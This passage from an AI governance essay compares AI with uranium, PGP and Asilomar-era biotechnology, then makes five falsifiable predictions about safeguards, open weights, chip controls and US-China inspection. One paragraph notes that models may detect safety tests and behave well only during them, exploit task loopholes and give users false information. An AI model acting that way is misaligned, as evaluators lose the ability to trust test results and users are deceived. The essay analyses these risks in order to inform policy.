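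A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Stealing uranium reduces the owner's stock and gives the thief only the amount taken, while a stolen model stays where it was and can also run in thousands of other places. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The encryption program PGP is a better comparison for copying than uranium, although a leading AI model needs expensive machines to run and PGP did not.

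The hazard may also include the system's own behaviour. Unlike a virus, an AI model might detect a safety test and behave well only during it. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks and give users false information, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed attempt to infect a mouse. AI can also help design its successor, whether or not its developer releases it, whereas the bacteria considered at Asilomar could not do genetic engineering.

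### Five conditional predictions

These predictions apply the earlier cases to AI. They are judgements, and they have time limits mainly so that events can prove them wrong.

1. Suppose a company has promised costly safeguards at some level of ability, and a rival then sells a model above that level without them. The company will narrow, redefine or drop its promise within a year. It would count against this if the company kept the safeguards for longer while visibly losing customers to the rival.
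2. If a company withholds a model because of a dangerous ability, someone will publish an open-weight model with a similar ability within about six months. Withholding will then have given defenders time to prepare without preventing the spread. A full year without a match would suggest that developers can contain such abilities better than Raschka's figures imply.
3. If the United States keeps its chip rules and algorithms go on improving at the historical rate, a Chinese developer will still match the best public model of December 2026 by the end of 2027. If none does, chips are a much stronger means of control than uranium was.
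4. If Congress passes binding limits on advanced AI, it will take most of the tests and safeguards from the companies' own policies, and at least some leading companies will support the law because it also binds their competitors. A law that capped training over the objections of every leading developer would be strong evidence against this.
5. The United States and China will not let each other's inspectors into their data centres while either expects to win the race. They are more likely to agree after an accident that frightens both, or once each can disrupt the other's work. The prediction fails if the country in front accepts inspection and a halt while it still expects to stay there, which the United States was not willing to do in 1946.
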